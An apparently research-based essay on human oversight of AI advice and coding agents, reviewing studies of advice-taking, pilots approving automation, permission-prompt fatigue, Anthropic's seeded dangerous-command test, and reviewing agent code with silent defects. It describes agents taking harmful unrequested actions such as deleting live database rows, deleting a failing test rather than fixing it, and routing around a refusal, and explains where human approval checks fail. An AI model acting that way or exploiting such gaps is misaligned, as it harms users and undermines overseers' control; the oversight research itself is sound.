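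Their caution would have served them well on one question. The advice gave a 20% chance that the carmaker Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and it did not. It gave a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of that year, and one did so on 29 December. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts by their squared error, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, where saying "50%" always scores 0.5. The table shows what would happen to someone who thought each event had an even chance and then gave the advice a low or a high weight:

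| Weight on the advice | Error on Tesla, where the advice pointed the right way | Error on sanctions, where it pointed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

People who discount all advice are less harmed by bad advice but also benefit less from good advice. Expertise would help more if it let people give little weight to the sanctions forecast and a lot to the Tesla forecast, but the professionals' overall accuracy gives little sign that they did this. The comparison is rough because the two groups also differed in age, sex and reward.

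Vodrahalli and colleagues asked dermatologists to decide whether to biopsy a skin lesion. They report that, much as with the laypeople, the labelled source of the advice affected whether the dermatologists used it but made little difference to how they used it.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested both advisers and their customers at a German bank. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past personal loans, and it predicted with 73% accuracy whether a borrower would default. In September 2021, 27 of the bank's advisers each judged ten loans, saw the AI's risk rating, and judged them again. They could earn ten euros for a correct recommendation.

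After seeing the rating, the bankers agreed with the AI's recommendation (to invest or not) in 70% of cases. They overruled it in the other 30%, but their final advice was not measurably better or worse than the AI's alone. A recommendation to invest is either right or wrong, so equal accuracy means that the bankers were right in only about half of the cases where they overruled the AI, which is no better than chance. An approval log would still have shown plenty of independent judgement.

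That autumn, the bank passed the advice on to 130 customers in two branches, who decided whether to invest in ten loans, saw the advice, and decided again. Some read that the advice came from an AI, some that it came from a banker working with an AI, and some that it came from a banker, with no mention of the AI. On the four loans for which the AI and the banker with AI gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 68% of the time when the source was the AI and 79% when a banker had been involved. Customers followed "a banker" and "a banker with an AI" about equally. In a separate online experiment, Yang and colleagues found no sign that people thought a human's involvement improved the advice. People seem to have found advice involving a human more comforting, particularly for the riskier loans.

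The human advisers differed from Logg's, which may explain why the results look opposite. Logg's were anonymous members of the public, whereas a customer in a bank branch has good reason to rate a banker above a stranger. The customers gained financially because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Had most been wrong, the same readiness to accept advice would have lost them money. This is also a warning for organisations that review an AI's output in several stages, because the mention of a human made customers readier to accept the advice even though the humans had not measurably improved its accuracy.

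### From algorithms to language models

The systems in these experiments were simple. Logg's algorithm was an average, Dietvorst's was a statistical formula, and the bank's was a network that sorted loans by risk. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm was, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation. Participants who thought of an algorithm this way may have trusted it for reasons that do not apply to a system that writes fluent paragraphs, so the exact weights from 2019 are a poor guide to how people treat a chatbot now. People still discounted advice in more recent data, the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled in 2026.

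A language model's recommendation can also change with details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the options. Vardi and Sedoc (2026) test for this in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*. They put the same question to a model repeatedly, reorder or reword the options, add detail and move to related situations, and record when the recommendation changes. Recommendations that survived more of these changes also tended to be ones on which independent people agreed. A reviewer could use such a test without knowing the right answer, but it detects instability rather than error. It would miss the mistake of an AI system that recommends deleting the sixty customers with warranty claims every time because it never consults the support database.

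### How much protection the adviser role gives

An adviser leaves the reviewer with the need to act and, if the procedure asks for one, a first answer of their own.

When people form their own answer before seeing advice, the advice has less effect, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a manager correctly estimates that 1,000 records are due for deletion and the AI wrongly says 1,200. If the manager gives the advice a weight of 0.3, the final figure is 1,060, which removes 70% of the AI's error. If the AI is right and the manager wrong, 70% of the manager's error stays. The pattern is similar with yes-or-no answers. In Berger's pooled data, people whose first answer differed from wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. Skitka's students, who had not given a first answer, followed about 65% of the wrong instructions. They were also busy steering, so the gap between those figures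 can't all be due to the first answer, but answering first may help to explain why one line of research finds too much reliance on machines and the other too little.

This protection fails when the person and the AI make the same mistake. A clerk who works from the same list of purchase dates will also mark the sixty customers for deletion, and the AI's recommendation will then look like confirmation. Answering first helps most when the person uses evidence that the AI did not, such as records in the support database.

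The effect of the need to act is harder to assess, because participants in all the judge-adviser experiments entered their final answers themselves. The need to act also gives no protection when the AI recommends leaving things alone, because a person can follow that advice by doing nothing. For example, if the system wrongly advises keeping 300 records that the company is obliged to delete, the records will stay if nobody acts.

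Having to carry out the action oneself is also a weak check for someone who is present. Skitka's students had to press the key, and the pilots who believed a false fire warning had to shut down the engine. In both cases the action was quick and they learned nothing new from it. Deleting records one customer at a time would leave the clerk time for second thoughts, but only because the work is slow. If the company adds a button that applies the AI's recommendation to all 1,200 records at once, the clerk is still formally taking advice, but what they see and do is almost the same as when an agent asks for permission.

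## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Requiring approval before each action protects people only if they notice when to refuse. Researchers tested this with airline pilots long before anyone was approving an AI agent's commands.

### Conflicts that pilots approved

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The pilots could reject the automation's proposed actions or intervene. Each descent contained a different conflict that would have given a pilot who understood the proposal reason to object.

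The conflicts were of two broad types, which Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, define. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break a flight constraint or regulation, or it may be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out badly. Both types could occur when an agent deletes old customer records:

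| Conflict | In the records example |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The company needs to keep some of the customers, because they have open warranty claims |
| Impossible goal | The records are no longer in the database |
| The automation does less than expected | The command leaves copies on the mailing list |
| The automation does more than expected | The command also deletes the customers' invoices |
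| The automation does it in an undesirable way | The command deletes the records during business hours and slows the whole system |

Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system combined with pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. This fits the habit Olson describes of checking mainly the instruments one expects to change. Similarly, a clerk who approves the deletion would probably check that the 1,200 customers were gone, but have no particular reason to look at the invoices.

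Olson and Sarter also varied whether the display presented information as text or graphics. In his dissertation on the same factors, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) names time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation as contributing to missed conflicts. His summary does not list the display among them, which suggests that the choice of display made little difference. The result for trust in the automation is surprising, since one might expect distrustful pilots to check more. Perhaps they used the automation less and so had a poorer idea of what it would do.

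The design of a display can also affect whether people catch errors. In a simulator study that Olson cites in his later paper on cockpit automation, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Olson also notes that a flight computer shows only a small part of its data at once, so pilots have to realise they need a piece of information and remember where to find it. A permission prompt creates the same problem if the evidence against an action is in another file or database.

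### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

A much larger test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic develops the Claude language models, and Claude Code is its agent for writing software. The company hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. It worked like this:

1. Each tester worked with the agent in an environment built for the study, and answered its permission prompts along the way.
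2. Partway through the session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.
3. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did, because only the text had changed.

In this seeded-error test, each tester saw one dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused it, a detection rate of 13.6% (95% range about 12% to 16%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

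That decline fits the idea that people stop reading, but it isn't conclusive. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may contain more people who never read carefully.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts, so readers cannot calculate the testers' sensitivity (d′). If the testers refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, d′ would be about 0.8 and the criterion about −1.5, which would mean they had some ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones but a very strong inclination to approve. If they refused ordinary prompts as often as dangerous ones, d′ would be zero.

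There are other reasons not to take 13.6% as the detection rate for developers in general. The study is Anthropic's own, and the company published it to support replacing most prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have understood the command and reasonably decided that it could do no harm in a test environment, which would have counted as a miss. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

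Anthropic also studied real work, where people do have something to lose. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions therefore do get past approval outside the laboratory. We can't calculate from this how often users catch them, because the flagged sessions are not typical and nobody counted the harmful actions that users refused.

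Some reviewers may also be careful even if the average reviewer is not. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would make little sense if nobody could do it well.

### A smaller independent experiment

Nobody seems to have repeated Anthropic's test independently. The closest experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had no company sponsor. In it, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

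Thirty-four of the participants had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 1.8, which means they could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well, and a criterion of about −0.7, which means they were inclined to approve.

Any of several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers, but the two studies together cannot show which one does. Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary language, including the data, the recipient or the amount of money. Participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third described actions that went too far, so they soon had a reason to be on guard. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, in some cases after dozens of harmless ones.

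The two studies also count different things as mistakes. Thirty of Yan's 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to do this, but many people might welcome it. Participants refused the other six actions 68% of the time, and even some of those are partly a matter of taste. A person who approved adding $12 of travel insurance, for example, may have noticed that it was not part of the task and wanted it anyway.

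Yan's experiment also gives a rough test of whether people check more carefully when they see fewer prompts. A second group of 44 people decided on only ten actions, including all seven that went too far. They approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. This small difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a working day with hundreds.

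The remaining 35 participants set rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information), they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. Their approval rate was higher than that of either other group, both overall and for each of the seven actions.

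Yan cannot say why. The comparison leaves out people who had chosen "never", who were perhaps the most cautious. Still, "ask" gave much less protection than its position between "allow" and "never" might suggest. Every action that involved reading private information went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them all without hindering the task, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much they stopped.

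### Do plans get more scrutiny than prompts?

Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but the gap could also appear if people checked both equally well and found more to object to in plans.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the proposals they would object to if they understood them, and refuses 1% of the others by mistake. The reviewer is exactly as careful with plans as with prompts:

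| | Share they would object to | Share they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 48% | 39% |
| Permission prompts | 2.5% | 3% |

These shares are invented, but not absurd. A plan can be safe and still use the wrong method, take on too much or be based on a misunderstanding of the request. A prompt asking for approval to run some tests gives a user much less to disagree with.

A survey of 203 developers supports this alternative. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked them why they intervene in an agent's work. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. People would first notice a wrong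 direction in the plan, so they might refuse many plans without looking for danger in any of them.

Plans also give people more information than requests to approve single actions. Wang, Li and Tian's *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents present their proposals, and reports that plans and side-by-side views of file edits tell the user the most, while most approval prompts in products on the market show only a one-line command. In the records example, a plan would show that the system will delete the exported copy after thirty days. A prompt to delete one file a month later would look harmless to anyone who had forgotten what was in it. People may therefore find more mistakes in plans even if they put no more effort into checking them.

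The 3% refusal rate for prompts is also hard to interpret on its own. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an acceptance rate of 93%, so refusals seem to have fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable commands. The mix of prompts may also have changed, because many users silence some of them. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

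The tester study gives good reason to think that prompts get little scrutiny, at least in that setting. If people refused few prompts only because most are harmless, they should still refuse a plainly dangerous one, but 86% of the testers did not. Nobody has run a matching test on plans. An experimenter could put the same mistake in a plan for half of the participants and in a single command for the rest, then compare how many in each group catch it. Until someone does this, the 39% shows that people push back on plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one.

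An agent may not follow its plan, even if people have checked the plan carefully. Asking them to approve both the plan and the individual commands could catch this, but only if they compare the commands with the plan.

### Why people stop reading

People have clicked through computer warnings for decades, partly because of what psychologists call habituation, a weakening response to something that recurs without consequence. Vance and colleagues studied it in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), using brain imaging, eye tracking and field experiments. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite that work as evidence that repeated exposure can reduce people's attention to warnings, and compare it with what users of coding agents now describe. They also cite research in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them.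 Repetition is therefore only part of the problem, since people may not understand a request even the first time they read it.

Approval fatigue covers at least three things that are easy to confuse. People may stop noticing the prompts because they all look alike, which is habituation in the narrow sense. They may be tired, or unwilling to keep interrupting their work. Or they may have learned that the actions they are asked to approve are nearly always harmless.

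Learning of this kind is partly reasonable. Someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are, and then sees 50 harmless ones, could sensibly put the chance that the next is dangerous at about one in 52, or 2%. Careful reading also takes time. A developer who gets 200 prompts a day and spends 20 seconds on each will spend more than an hour reading them. But even a 2% chance can be too high to ignore when the damage would be serious.

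Each explanation suggests a different fix. Changing how the prompts look might help people who no longer notice them, but would do little for people who are tired and need fewer prompts or a break. People who have learned to expect nothing dangerous might check more if they were occasionally shown a planted error and told afterwards if they had missed it. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is compatible with all three explanations.

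Fatigue can also lead people to turn the prompts off, so that they check nothing before the agent acts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which also involved the first problem, the prompt did not give enough information for a sensible decision, so closer attention would not have helped much. For instance, a prompt may show a script's name but not what the script will do to the user's files. The reports cannot show how common such accidents are, because people don't write reports about the sessions that went well.

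### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

| How they handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
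| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look similar. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

These self-reports aren't entirely consistent. In a separate question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, although fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Some may have meant they pay attention to the requests they consider important. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so the exact percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

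About three-quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but like the pilots' monitoring, it only helps when the danger is visible in the request. A familiar-looking action can still do more than the person expects. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and found that it had changed others as well.

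People are also less cautious when they think the environment is safe. In the survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. This adds to the suspicion that some of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command because they knew they were in a test environment. That wouldn't explain the drop later in the session, unless the testers became more confident over time that it was a test.

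Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions carefully before approving them. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved at least one of these types without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. A developer can read all the finished code without learning that the agent deleted a file or sent data elsewhere while working on it.

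Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how many prompts they approved. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Some people may be more aware of their habits, or more honest about them. Either way, the result gives little reason to expect that emailing staff a warning would improve their checking.

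Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more of the remaining requests without close review. This could reflect well-founded trust in a reliable agent, but it means developers may scrutinise requests least where the agent can do the most damage.

Developers who inspect diffs, which show the lines an agent has added or removed, less often skipped review when approving four of the more sensitive types of action, such as destructive commands and access to secrets. A survey can't rule out that these developers are just more careful people. But a diff also gives the reviewer something definite to compare with their request, which a one-line command often does not.

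A refusal can be ambiguous too. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests, then watched the agent continue another way and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had meant to set. Agents often look for an alternative after a refusal, which helps when the user objected only to the method. But suppose a clerk refuses the command to delete the 1,200 records because sixty of the customers have open warranty claims. If the prompt offers only "yes" and "no", the refusal blocks that command without telling the agent about the claims, so its next proposal may include the same sixty customers.

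## Supervising an AI that acts without asking

Refusing a command at least keeps the records in place while the clerk explains the problem. If the AI system acts without asking, the clerk can protect the sixty customers only by stopping the deletion in time or finding and reversing the mistake afterwards.

A person can stop an action under way only if they are watching at the right moment, know what normal progress looks like and can decide on incomplete evidence. A reviewer of finished work can choose when to start and has the whole result to examine, but must work out what the system did and why, often without having followed any of it. Some of the damage may also be permanent by then.

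### Controllers as managers of exceptions

In the 1990s, aviation planners wanted pilots to choose their own routes and keep their distance from other aircraft, while air traffic controllers stepped in only when something went wrong. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) tried out this arrangement with four controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher. The system did not exist yet, so the participants received mock pages from its rule book and worked through an imagined incident on still pictures of a radar screen.

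In the incident, two streams of traffic crossed, and one aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting just after starting a climb. Nobody could tell how high it was, or whether it would land nearby or carry on to its home base. The controllers considered several responses:

- Take control of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. Others objected that this would cause a "mad scramble", and that five miles might be twice the distance needed.
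- Leave the pilots in control but have them announce every manoeuvre. One controller said that someone dealing with an emergency would have no time to listen.
- Take control of only the nearest aircraft. The controllers could not predict what the ones behind would do, and thought that mixing the two kinds of control could make things worse.
- Warn the incoming pilots. Without knowing where the silent aircraft was going, the controllers had little to tell them.

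They agreed on none of these. One finally asked, "do we have to do anything?", and another said that the pilots could probably see the silent aircraft better on their own displays.

Dekker and Woods concluded that when to intervene cannot be separated from how. Controllers who act early don't know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many of them, which slows traffic and is hard to justify to pilots who see nothing wrong. If they wait, they will know more, but they will have to take over a few aircraft in detail, with little time left and the situation getting worse.

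The study was small and had no time limit, so it shows how controllers reasoned but not how often they would fail. Dekker and Woods found the same dilemma with other incidents, such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, and they doubt that experience would remove it. After a late intervention that felt like a close call, controllers may start to intervene early, but then they can't tell whether they needed to. Without evidence that their caution helps, they may drift back to waiting.

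### The same dilemma with a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to write and run a script that deletes the 1,200 old customer records. The script deletes 100 records a minute, and five of each 100 belong to customers with open warranty claims.

| When | What the developer knows | What stopping achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion starts | The agent has not opened the support database | Saves all sixty customers |
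| After four minutes | The support system is reporting missing customers | Saves forty; someone has to restore twenty |
| After twelve minutes | Support staff cannot find customers who have claims | Saves nobody; someone has to restore all sixty |

At the start, the developer has only a hunch that the agent is about to open the support database, and it may not need to. Stopping the agent also creates work. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that agents did not get back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop them, rewrite the instructions and start again.

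If a restart takes 15 minutes and restoring sixty customers takes sixty hours, stopping the agent before the deletion is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 0.4%. A hunch is therefore enough reason to stop a large deletion. But users have reason for a 0.4% suspicion all day while an agent works, and a developer who stopped it every time would be back to approving each step.

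It is also unclear what counts as an exception. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, where events depart from what people expect, from an exception, where whoever is in charge is not handling them well. A failing test is an anomaly, but coding agents run into these constantly and usually repair the code, so nobody needs to step in. Deleting the test instead is an exception. A developer can tell the two apart only by following what the agent does next, which takes time.

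The developer must also decide how much control to take. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a range of interventions, including pausing a system, steering it in detail for a while, and temporarily changing its data or thresholds. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) adds that stopping an agent works only if the system properly handles actions that are in progress or just completed. It might abort at once, finish the current step or undo earlier ones. If the developer stops the script halfway through a batch, some customers may be gone from the database but still on the mailing list.

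Coding agents are easier to supervise than aircraft in one respect, because most of their work can wait. A developer who pauses an agent while it edits files on a test copy loses a few minutes, whereas an air traffic controller can't pause planes in flight. The dilemma is hardest when the agent's actions have immediate effects elsewhere, such as deleting live records or sending emails.

An alarm does not remove the dilemma, because someone still has to choose when it goes off. If the company sets one for any command that deletes more than 500 records, it will never sound for a script that deletes them in batches of 100. If the company sets the limit at ten, the alarm will interrupt a lot of harmless work. Dekker and Woods would prefer a machine that keeps people informed of how much difficulty it is having with the task, so that they can look into a problem before they have to take over.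 That would help with many failures, but not this one, because the agent never consulted the support database and so would report no difficulty with the deletion.

### Reviewing work that someone else did

Developers often avoid the dilemma by not watching the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The users rarely monitored an agent while it ran, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. Some noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suggest that monitoring seemed unnecessary to these developers because they had broken the work into small tasks and planned to check the results.

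That check was difficult. Developers said they understood an agent's code only superficially because they had not written it, and one spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. They also felt they had to reread all the code after each correction, since the agent might have changed other parts of it.

One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. The records script would pass a test that checks whether 1,200 customers are gone.

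### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review finished code when the tests are incomplete. The 36 participants, most with intermediate Python programming skills, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent edited the file directly, and the participant could then read the code, run it, change it or question the agent. Before handing in the work, participants had to run and pass a set of automatic checks. Instructions at the start warned them that these checks covered only basic functions.

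Each participant saw three kinds of result, twice each:

- Correct code, which passed the checks.
- A silent defect, which also passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.
- A visible failure, which failed the checks and came with a comment that exposed the problem.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they found and repaired only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average depends as much on which defects were chosen as on the reviewers.

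Few of them had skipped checking altogether. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got on each of the 71 tasks:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more without a targeted check. The largest loss was the 25 tasks in which they did some extra checking but no check that matched the task. In 23 cases the extra checking stayed general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, participants misread evidence that was on the screen.

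### Why people felt sure

In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where participants missed a silent defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.08 on the task where they caught 8% of the defects and 4.50 on the one where they caught 75%.

In one task, the code had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. It still gave the right total for an example without a refund. It also gave the right total for an example with a cancelled charge, which is sensible to test but is a different risk. A participant could run both tests, see two right answers and feel thorough, but still miss the error.

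The value of a check depends on how differently right and wrong code respond to it:

odds of a defect after a pass = odds before × (chance that defective code passes ÷ chance that correct code passes)

Defective and correct code both pass an example without a refund, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds that the code is defective, however often someone runs it. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund should give zero. The defective code fails that test every time, so a pass would rule the defect out. Confidence seems to have depended more on the number of good results than on what those results could prove.

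How thorough people felt was a somewhat better guide to whether they had caught a defect than how confident they felt. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. But they gave these ratings after the task, and finding a defect may make someone feel thorough. Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate catches from misses.

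A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. A brief effect would be consistent with how people stop reading permission prompts after a run of harmless ones.

Feedback looks more promising. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do an extra check, but when the evidence was in front of them, they recognised the defect in 19 of 20 cases, compared with 11 of 15 earlier. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since two-thirds of the agent's results were faulty and one participant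 began to expect a trap. The study does not show whether participants also became more likely to "correct" code that was already right.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in everyday use, Claude Code users approve actions less often and interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience. A turn here is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes or asks something, or when the user interrupts it.

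| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with no manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic, which sells the agent, takes this as a sign that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures to mean that these users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are accurate, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine turns in ten still ran without an interruption.

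Interruptions would rise somewhat even if nobody watched more closely, because a user who has switched off the approval prompts can object before the turn ends only by interrupting. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If it did, and users with and without prompts each interrupted at a constant rate whatever their experience, those rates would have to be about 1% of turns with prompts and 21% without. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

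Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Interrupting a slow agent shows that someone is present, but not that they would notice a wrong command.

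Like the approval rate, the number of interventions depends partly on how good the agent is. *Wink* (2026) describes a live trial in which engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session when their coding agent had a mechanism for correcting its own mistakes. At Anthropic, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in the last months of 2025, while the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled.

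Independent data suggest that people object mostly after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something did not work. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users could not rely on its questions to know when to check its work.

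People therefore seem to scrutinise single commands less and the direction and results of the work more. That may suit programming, where a developer can usually discard bad code. It is less suitable for deletions, which people can prevent by refusing a permission prompt but not by objecting after the AI's turn.

Users may also miss problems that are hard to see. They pushed back about equally often whether or not they wrote any of the code themselves. Yet an automatic scanner found that changes introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together. Users also kept more of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code, 65% against 56%. Baumann and colleagues say this could mean better code or less scrutiny. The scanner's results make the second explanation more worrying, although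 the sessions may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of software people were building.

### Losing the knowledge needed to intervene

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI agent weakens the skills that oversight requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator least prepared for the rare failures that the machine cannot handle. Someone who no longer writes database scripts gradually forgets what can go wrong with them, and if they haven't followed the agent's work, they also don't understand the current situation.

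They also describe a possible feedback loop. AI developers often use people's approval as a training signal. If tired reviewers approve whatever proposals sound confident and are easy to skim, training may produce more of them, which would make later reviews harder.

Dissanayake's results support one part of this argument. Self-rated beginners in Python repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, whereas experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Still, knowing the work seems to help a reviewer in a way that experience with the tool does not replace. The study did not follow participants over time, so it cannot show whether using agents erodes this knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies suggesting that it might, including one that found weaker brain connectivity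 in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

People might also learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Participants in Dissanayake's experiment did better in the second half, which suggests that people can learn, but they had been told what they had missed. In ordinary work, a silent defect may go unnoticed for months, and by then the reviewer may not connect it with the check that failed.

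The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that checking every step more closely is neither possible nor useful. An agent can produce more in an hour than anyone could read, and having to read it all would leave little point in delegating. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people only need to be able to intervene when it matters. Its own tester study, in which most people approved a dangerous command, supports the first point.

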